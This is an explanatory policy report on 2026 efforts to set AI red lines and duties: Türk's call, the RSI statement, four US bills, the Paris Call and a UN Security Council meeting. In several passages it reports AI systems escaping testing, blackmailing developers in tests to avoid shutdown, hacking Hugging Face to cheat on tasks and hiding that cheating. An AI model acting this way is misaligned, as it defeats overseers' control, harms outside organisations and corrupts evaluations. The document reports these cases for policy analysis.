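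Türk came closer to naming a red line than the Global Call's signatories had. He told the council that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, observes that both have already happened. An OpenAI model escaped and reached Hugging Face in July, and the blackmail occurred in several companies' published tests. If governments prohibited AI that fits Türk's description, they would have to decide what to do about existing models. The Beijing scientists faced the same difficulty.

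He addressed only the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chain, a smaller group than the Global Call addresses. This has a practical advantage because developers need chips and chipmaking machines from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. These places could therefore put pressure on the US and Chinese governments that most signatories of a universal treaty could not.

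Türk has limited influence over the main hosts. He won his second term in July despite opposition from the United States and Russia, according to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that countries were bringing competing proposals on AI to the same session. Like Guterres, Türk speaks for no state, so his call doesn't change any country's score.

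### The 2026 statement on self-improvement

On 24 September 2026, a year after the launch, CeSIA and The Future Society issued a new statement with AI Safety Connect, which runs AI safety events for diplomats and companies. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It asks governments to limit this "until it can be done safely", arguing that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond.

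At present, companies set their own limits on self-improvement, measure their own models and judge the results. The organisers want governments to use the companies' limits as the basis for a common threshold that independent experts verify. They add three requests:

- an independent authority to which developers must show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, even if they use those systems only internally
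- outside auditors who choose what to test and can publish what they find
- rapid public reporting of serious incidents, with arrangements for an international response and for shutting systems down.

These requests belong to the regulated tier. The 2026 signatories endorsed the duties directly, whereas the text signed in 2025 demanded prohibitions and left the duties in the notes. The new text contains one limit, which is conditional and which the organisers call a threshold. Covering internal use, as the text requests, would also close the gap that some lawyers see in the EU's AI Act.

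The new limit in the 2026 statement is stricter in one respect than the website's earlier example. The website's red line covers systems that can improve themselves without human authorisation, so a company could tell its best model to design and train a successor and stay within the line if staff approved each stage. Under the 2026 statement, that approval would not be enough if the work crossed the common threshold. The new limit would affect the example model only if that model could also do AI research.

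Support for the statement was much narrower. By 28 September, four days after its release, 22 organisations and nine individuals had backed it, mostly from the AI safety field, compared with more than 300 individuals for the Global Call. The difference doesn't show that the duties deterred supporters, because the statement was so new and its organisers may have sought fewer famous names.

The organisers asked more governments to join the leaders who had called for AI to be kept under control, and asked all governments to open talks on international thresholds and an authority to verify them. The Future of Life Institute, one of the signatory organisations, responded to the leaders' call on 28 September with *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), which argued for making companies limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

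## Bans and licensing in bills before the US Congress

Members of the US Congress drafted four bills to limit AI while campaigners were asking governments for such limits. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines prohibitions with licensing, while the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act rely on duties. None is law, but all four appeared within five months and were written for the same legislature, so they are easier to compare than treaties negotiated decades apart.

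### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports two definitions of superintelligence: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

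Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published three weeks earlier, used a broader definition. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. An AI that matched but did not exceed human performance would have been illegal under that definition, but might only need a licence under the later one.

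The bill also prohibits any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six such traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and mentions the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company. These are behaviour red lines, and four of the five Beijing red lines have a rough counterpart among them.

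Other advanced systems, which the sponsors define as those trained with 10^25 or more operations, would first face a pause and then licensing:

1. Work on these systems stops as soon as the law takes effect.
2. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence hires its staff and writes safety rules, with advice from a scientific and technical board.
3. The pause ends once the department is fully staffed and its rules are clear.
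4. From then on, a company needs a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It must submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release.

Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The third step gives the executive branch a lot of influence over the length of the pause, since a president could prolong it for years by leaving posts empty.

The compute trigger of 10^25 operations is the same as the EU's and will go out of date in the same way. A developer that trained a dangerous model with less compute would avoid the pause and would not need a charter. It would still be subject to the ban on precursor traits, which depends on what a system can do.

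### Whether the ban would outlaw existing models

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the precursor list would make today's frontier AI illegal. His best evidence is the sponsors' press release, in which they described current models as able to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI".

Whether current models have the research trait is debatable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Schlangen accepts that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. A defender of the bill could reply that a model that runs experiments for human researchers automates only part of the process.

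The evidence on hacking and deception is stronger. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in the OpenAI escape, more than a thousand agents hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating. The model behind them therefore seems to have at least two of the listed traits, and one is enough. Schlangen's claim is right about the strongest models, whatever "automate" means.

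The bill's ban may also cover much weaker models. Many chatbots can bluff in a card game, which is a way of deceiving humans, one of the traits the bill lists. The bill bans possession, and its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so someone who kept a downloaded model after reading that it had misled testers could in principle be at risk of prosecution. A court might read the list more narrowly, because each trait is supposed to be one that could lead to superintelligence.

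Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That answers the fear of a total halt, but not the argument that the bill would ban existing frontier models. The sponsors may not see that argument as an objection, since they cited the abilities of existing models as a reason to pass the bill. Still, the bill would go much further than its title suggests, because a legislator who wants to prevent superintelligence would also have to vote to outlaw products that companies already sell.

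### Three bills that rely on duties

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the other three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None has a list of forbidden abilities.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the bills. Its original version, from July 2026, relied on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. According to FAI's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress’s best*, government-licensed private organisations would assess whether each very large developer's framework was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, and an outside auditor would certify that the developer followed it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the Commerce Department would intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but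 could then suspend or restrict the model even inside the company.

Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists among these the theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. The act would require a report after such deception happened, whereas the Beijing scientists wanted to outlaw systems capable of it. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

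Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would license deployment by requiring developers to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would leave the testing to independent organisations.

The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or customers used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. If the law had applied last summer, OpenAI would probably have been liable for the attack on Hugging Face.

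The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, limit how fast a company's models improve or the inputs used to develop them. A limit on inputs would be easier to check but would restrain progress less. If CAISI let companies triple their training compute each year, and better methods also made each operation three times as productive, effective compute could still grow ninefold. A limit on capabilities would cover both gains, but it would need an agreed measure of capability, and OpenAI and Anthropic were disagreeing about such a measure that same week.

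Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of these three bills, but they criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, those measures would apply from January 2029.

### The example model under the four bills

The table assumes that the example model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, is large enough for each bill to cover it.

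| Bill | Forbidden outright | What needs permission | Who decides | The example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and any system with a precursor trait | Building or releasing other systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Banned if its help with a pathogen counts as "uplift"; otherwise paused, then licensed |
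| FRONTIER Act | Nothing | Nothing in advance | Private verifiers, with Commerce able to step in | Legal unless Commerce blocks it |
| MONITOR Act | Nothing | Release | The new regulator, after independent testing | Legal to train, but needs approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Nothing | No licence, but models must meet government standards before use | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary | Legal if it meets the standards and the Secretary does not block it |

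The pathogen trait matters most under the Sanders and Casar bill. Because the trait is a capacity, a filter that refused dangerous questions might not make the model legal if the model still had the underlying ability. Under the other bills, the developer could cite the filter as a reason to allow the release.

A model that copies its weights on command probably doesn't show a precursor trait, because the copy works exactly like the original and the model has not modified its own functions. If the model later copied itself to a stranger's server without being told to, the FRONTIER Act would require its developer to report a loss of control. The server's owner could also seek damages under the SAFE AI Act.

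### Sponsors by party

No Republican joined Sanders and Casar in introducing their bill, and Schiff's bill has no Republican backer. The original FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Obernolte, the California Republican who led it with Trahan, has not formally joined her revised version, although she says they are still talking. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

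The bills have made little progress in committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records that the House sent the original FRONTIER Act to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee, where it was pending in September. No committee appears to have voted on any of the four bills by early December, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

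Some Republicans have backed duties alone, but none have backed a ban combined with duties. This is weak evidence that the ban deterred them, because other features of the Sanders and Casar bill could have done so. It also includes a new Cabinet department, an immediate pause and prison sentences, and it was written by two of the most left-wing members of Congress. Nobody has offered the same legislators two bills that differ only in whether they include a ban.

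The two versions of the FRONTIER Act suggest that many Republicans want limits on state AI laws in return for federal duties. The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The revised version does not override stronger state laws, and it has lost its Republican co-leader, at least for now. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar trade in a September draft by Senate negotiators, under which the government could block unsafe models and federal law would override state AI laws. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act shows that at least one Republican will accept strong federal duties without limits on state laws.

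The concession would lose support elsewhere. In September 2026 the advocacy group ARI joined more than a dozen other organisations in urging Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards (ARI, 2026). Their minimum demands also included binding safety standards and mandatory independent evaluations, but not a ban. One of the groups was the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the *Statement on Superintelligence* a year earlier.

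Some people who favour regulation objected to the ban itself, and found the duties less attractive with the ban attached. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and is open to a pause of several years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban by one country. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a "more measured approach".

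### Reactions from the White House and industry

President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and in the week the Sanders and Casar bill appeared he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

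The administration has since moved closer to imposing safety duties on developers. The order Trump signed in June made reviews of new models voluntary, but by December Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The White House may therefore object more to Congress making the checks permanent than to the checks themselves.

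The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all asked for more government oversight, although they may not want these bills. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. An OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer went further than their companies and publicly supported the ban on superintelligence. The engineer stressed that he was not speaking for his employer.

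Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act like its reliance on private verifiers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argued that a competitive market of verifiers could keep up with the technology better than fixed rules, according to Capitol Releases.

### Casar's narrower ban

On 6 November, a day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released five days later, he proposed a "skinny bill" that would stop AI from building better AI without restraint until people had more control over the situation. He called it an important priority for the new Congress and thought it might win some Republican votes.

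Casar expects to gain Republican support with a skinny bill that contains a single prohibition and omits the department and the licences. His judgement is at odds with the idea that adding duties to a ban widens its support. But it would also drop most of the original bill's prohibitions, so even if he is right, the licensing might not be what kept Republicans away.

He would also have to define what he wants to ban. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Engineers already ask models to fix the code that trains the next model. A ban covering this would stop much of the ordinary work at AI companies, but a ban allowing any research that staff approve would have the same loophole as the Global Call's example.

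The SAFE AI Act could also restrict self-improvement, by letting CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could adjust the rule as the technology changed, but it could also never impose one. Maloy has already accepted this oversight power as part of a package of duties, whereas no Republican has yet publicly backed Casar's version.

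## The 2026 leaders' call for control and the Paris Call

On 21 September 2026, two days before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Seven weeks later, a smaller group of governments and several companies that build such models signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The leaders behind these two texts were running governments when they signed, unlike most of the politicians who signed the Global Call, who had left office.

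### Three requests and a principle

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, started the September call. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which has three requests:

- companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks
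- governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

All three belong to the regulated tier. The leaders also declare that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, but this declaration does not name anything that a developer may not do. A company that built a model able to copy itself could argue that its staff were still in control because they were watching the servers. A red line would need to be more specific, such as a ban on systems that nobody can switch off. The signatories have therefore backed duties, and their scores for prohibitions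 do not change.

The leaders ask companies for "mandatory" testing, though only a government can make testing mandatory for all of them. The leaders don't promise to pass laws requiring it. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, where the AI Act already requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them. The other 12 could honour the call without changing their laws.

The proposed institution would also be much weaker than the inspectorate that OpenAI outlined in 2023. If AI crossed a threshold, states would only hold a meeting, and the leaders don't specify any thresholds or what governments would do after meeting. The wording is easy to misread. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (2026), a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, includes a news agency's summary in which the institution would instead hold governments to account by summoning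 states that cross the agreed limits.

The leaders also did not ask anyone to stop development. Støre said development of the most advanced models must go at a pace that lets people keep control. According to the Norwegian press release, Stubb described a choice between competing, cooperating and slowing development, and preferred cooperation. In the Finnish version, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the third option is withdrawing.

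Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' calls that week but wanted much more. His *Statement* (2026) asks every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable for harm, and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. It also calls for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement. His proposal thus combines a prohibition with licensing, neither of which is in the leaders' call.

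### Twenty countries

The launch list has 22 names. Finland accounts for two of them, since both its president and its prime minister signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries:

- in Europe, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- in Asia and the Middle East, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
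- in Africa, Kenya and South Africa
- Australia and Canada.

Other counts differ. Aguirre wrote of 22 countries, which is the number of names. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The 21 may include Finland twice, or another leader may have joined overnight. The call stayed open to others, and within days the organisers of the Global Call cited more than 27 heads of state and government, so at least five more had apparently signed.

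Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. International law presumes that a foreign minister, like a head of government, can represent the state, so these signatures count too. All 20 countries therefore reach "signature of a non-binding text" for the duties. Eleven of them had not signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, although five of those belong to the EU, which had signed it. The other six are Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway and South Africa.

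Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Russia was not on the launch list either, so no permanent member of the UN Security Council was among the first signatories. The Netherlands, which makes essential chipmaking machines, was the only major supplier of AI hardware to join at the start, without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

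### Incidents and warnings

The leaders' call cites AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. These incidents may explain its timing better than the proposal's design does.

Two cases from that summer fit the description. OpenAI agents escaped from a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Researchers had long predicted this kind of behaviour. On the day the leaders published their call, the UN's scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's statement.

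The leaders also cite warnings from scientists and executives, and Støre himself emphasized these more. Five days before the launch, he said that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had declared that they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that warnings from the heads of America's largest AI companies had led him to contact colleagues abroad about a political response. The week before, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had also signed an appeal to slow development.

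The executives' influence is hard to separate from that of the incidents, because the executives may have been reacting partly to them. Either could explain the new support even if the idea of combining bans with duties played no part, since the leaders' call contains no specific ban.

No government signed the Global Call, which campaigners launched during the same UN week a year earlier and which asked for prohibitions. When two governments asked for duties instead, 20 countries signed at once. Governments may prefer duties to prohibitions, but this comparison is weak evidence for that because too much else had changed. The agents had broken into real organisations, and the new request came from prime ministers, who can recruit other prime ministers more easily than campaigners can.

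The incidents can't be the whole explanation either, because 27 countries had backed work on thresholds and safety tests in Seoul two years before any agent escaped. The events of 2026 may better explain why heads of government signed this time and why they used the word "mandatory".

When NRK asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what such an appeal changes, he conceded that it was a fair question. But he saw little choice other than to use every diplomatic and political tool, because a few companies in a few countries control the most advanced research.

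### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace, and about 50 people attended in person or by video. Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the leaders of eight other countries, the US Treasury Secretary, representatives of the UN and the OECD, and the heads of seven AI companies. The text they discussed includes promises from the companies, unlike the September call. It is separate from the statement from the 2025 Paris summit.

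The table follows the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which gives the text in full.

| Who | Firm commitments | Points they only recognise or acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, researchers and developers | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks; non-sensitive test results in a standard format, with a public repository; strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; information sharing and early warning | The value of common incident categories and timely reports of serious incidents |
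| Governments | Confidential channels for whistleblowers, without retaliation | The need for laws on who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Developers | Disclosure of models' abilities, limitations and known risks; support for independent evaluation "where appropriate"; a way to shut down models within their control; work on a clear internal governance structure | The risk when someone removes a model's safeguards; the importance of constant monitoring, internal testing and protection for researchers who report problems |

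The developers promised less on independent evaluation than the leaders had requested in September. They agreed to support it where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing practices. A company that already invites outside testers would not have to change anything, and one that refuses them could argue that outside testing is not appropriate in its case.

The tougher-sounding promise is strict compliance with safety standards, overseen by national authorities and independent evaluators. It depends on an authority having set or recognised a standard. In the EU, the AI Act and its Code of Practice provide some standards. In the United States, where Congress has passed none of the four bills, Anthropic and OpenAI have no binding federal safety standards to comply with.

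The shutdown commitment adds the most. Developers must be able to stop a model even during training or internal use, which the AI Act, read narrowly, does not cover. The commitment would have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, if OpenAI had noticed in time. However, developers promise only to have a shutdown mechanism, and the text doesn't specify when they must use it. The commitment also covers only operations within their control, which excludes copies on other people's computers. That makes it milder than the Global Call's termination principle, and easier to accept for signatories such as Mistral that publish model weights.

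Publishing a model's weights also allows "abliteration", in which someone edits the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developers acknowledge this risk but want to preserve the benefits of open models, and they don't commit to a solution.

Neither text has a compute trigger, so the size of the example model doesn't matter. Under the September call, the developer would have the model tested before release and give independent evaluators access. Under the Paris Call, the developer would also disclose the known risks and keep a way to shut the model down. The detailed results on pathogens would probably count as sensitive and stay out of the public repository. If the evaluators then found that the model could copy itself without instructions, the developer could still release it, because neither text requires a developer to stop because of a test result.

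### Shared tests without shared limits

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, the French centre that helped organise the Global Call, says the Paris Call lacks teeth. The article also points out that the Paris Call sets no shared risk limits. Its text confirms this, as it plans common methods for measuring danger but sets no common threshold for when the danger is too high.

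The common framework would let outsiders compare two companies' results on the same test, but each company would still set its own limit, as under the Seoul commitments. The ministers in Seoul planned to propose shared thresholds by a fixed date. The Paris Call praises the companies' commitments from that summit but does not revive the ministers' plan.

In the Paris Call's defence, governments can hardly agree on a limit until they agree on how to measure it. That may be why some of CeSIA's allies endorsed the text. They include AI Safety Connect, which had joined CeSIA in September to demand a common threshold for self-improvement, and LawZero, the research organisation of Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Beijing red lines. They may see the Paris Call as a first step that doesn't rule out limits later.

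### Six countries or nine

Official sources differ on who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including both Hugging Face and the company whose agents had hacked it: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

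The Dutch government's list, posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. It includes three companies that were not among the seven at the meeting and leaves out one that was, which suggests that it records signatures rather than attendance and that the three countries joined late. Somebody may still have confused the two, because the nine countries listed are exactly France and the eight whose leaders attended. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open and the page's list was being updated. Stanciuc still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November. Six signatures are therefore certain and three more are likely.

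The texts also differ in the areas they say need quick results. The Canadian text lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. Canada appears to have posted its version about an hour before France did, so it may have used an earlier draft. The addition has little practical effect, because none of the commitments that follow creates a way to verify anything.

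The United States took part through its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, but did not sign. Stanciuc reports that China, Google and Meta had not signed either. Google and Meta had accepted the Seoul commitments in 2024, so the Paris Call lacks two of the most important developers on the earlier list.

### Why fewer governments signed

Five of the six certain signatories of the Paris Call had also signed the September call. The other 15 of the 20 countries that signed in September, including Germany, Spain and Australia, did not sign in Paris. The heavier commitments may have deterred them, as the theory that deeper agreements attract fewer members would predict. The Paris Call requires governments to protect whistleblowers and publish test results, whereas the September call mostly asks companies and the UN to act.

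A simpler explanation is that nobody had asked the 15 countries. Macron chose the guests, and Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) described an invitation to various specialists and researchers three days beforehand. None of the 15 is among the countries whose leaders the Élysée listed as present. Of the eight foreign leaders who attended, five signed almost immediately, or all eight if the Dutch list is right. That rate is high, but hosts tend to invite people who already agree with them.

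No government appears to have publicly explained why it did not join. The 15 absences therefore count as "no reply" to the Paris Call and are weak evidence that its stricter duties deterred any government. The United States is a clearer case because its representative took part and it still did not sign, though not signing is not an explicit rejection of the text.

The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that, at the Paris Peace Forum that week, the United Arab Emirates and dozens of other countries joined a separate declaration on protecting children. The Emirates had signed the September call but are on neither list for the Paris Call. As in Évian and Geneva, protecting children attracted wider agreement than the dangers of frontier models.

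### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, did not sign the September call at its launch. In the same week he said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) describes the same plan after the Paris meeting. Britain may have preferred to save its support for its own initiative, though no official seems to have given that reason.

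Britain has since worked to connect its plan with Norway's. On 12 November the two countries' AI ministers signed a statement of intent, agreeing to look for ways for British and Norwegian initiatives to support each other in international forums. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also provides for the countries' AI bodies to share practices on testing and security, but it creates no legal obligations.

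On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact". He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four subjects for the compact: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Despite the title, none of these is itself a prohibition. The first three closely match the September call, so a country that signed the call would have little reason to refuse the compact.

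The main difference is the forum. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, India and Japan, none of which signed in September. Of its 19 member countries, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye were on the launch list. If Britain persuaded the rest, it would fill the largest gaps in the earlier call. But G20 leaders normally adopt texts by consensus, so any member could insist on weaker wording, as happened in the weapons talks. Britain could instead keep the compact stricter by offering it only to willing members, but it would then probably lose some of the countries that make the G20 worth using.

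Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. Putting the principles first fits his business secretary's objection to acting alone, since a G20 agreement would spread the risk. Meanwhile, Britain has declined to require independent checks at home but is asking other governments to agree to them.

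## How the United States, China, Russia and other states answered at the UN

The United States, China and Russia were not among the first signatories of the leaders' call, and none of them signed the Paris Call. But all three explained their positions at the United Nations the week the leaders published their call. Most governments spoke about AI in the General Assembly that week, and the Security Council met to discuss frontier AI.

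### The Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France, which presided over the Security Council that month, convened the meeting. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Yoshua Bengio told the ambassadors that companies' AI agents had escaped containment, attacked other computers and changed their answers to hide their cheating. The companies argue that competition prevents them from slowing down, but Bengio called the race "the product of choices" they had made themselves. He wanted governments to license frontier AI.

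Bengio had also addressed the Council a year earlier, two days after the launch of the Global Call, and spoke in favour of international red lines. He raised licensing in the later address.

The heads of three companies also spoke in 2026. The table combines Stanciuc's report with Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

| Speaker | Proposed ban | Proposed duties and other measures |
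|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | None reported | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of AI incidents and shared reporting |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | None reported | Strong evidence that a system can be kept safe before a company builds it; common standards; rapid incident reports |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Using AI to develop biological weapons | Ways for states to evaluate models and verify each other's commitments; common testing standards; notification of serious incidents |
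| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | None reported | Mandatory sharing of the full records of what agents did; more open-source AI |

Only Amodei combined a prohibition with duties. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on AI-designed biological weapons.

Such a ban would be easy to support partly because it would add little to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop these weapons, with or without AI. In 2004 the Security Council also required every state to outlaw their development by terrorists and other private groups. Someone who used the example model to work on a pathogen would probably already be breaking the law, but the model's developer might not be. A ban on releasing models that can give such help would restrain developers much more, but it would also be broader.

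Amodei's ban could still be a useful basis for his second proposal. Governments that had agreed on one specific prohibition would have a reason to develop tests for it, and they could later use the same methods for stricter rules.

The members replied in more general terms. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared AI to atomic energy and wanted countries to write rules within the UN. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, hoped for a single set of global standards and promised to put AI at the centre of the G20's work in 2027. He said of the executives' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Neither that report nor *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) mentions any member discussing licensing or the ban on biological weapons.

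Zhang (2026) reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that the two Chinese developers were also expected to brief the Council. But 尚 and 谭 name only Bengio and the three executives as invited speakers. The Council therefore heard proposals from American companies for rules that would also have to bind Chinese companies.

The Council is also unlikely to create its own body to deal with AI. *Aware but Unwired*, a report the Center on International Cooperation published two weeks before the meeting, finds that this would require a consensus that the permanent members do not have. It recommends using existing tools instead, such as regular briefings.

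### The United States

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, according to the unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He argued that broad over-regulation stifles innovation and makes tyrannical uses of AI more likely. He also called concern about "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation that hinders progress.

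The day before, however, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The convention has no inspectors, so a working system would fill a gap. But the plan would use AI to enforce an existing ban on weapons without restricting AI itself, so it does not count as support for a red line on frontier models.

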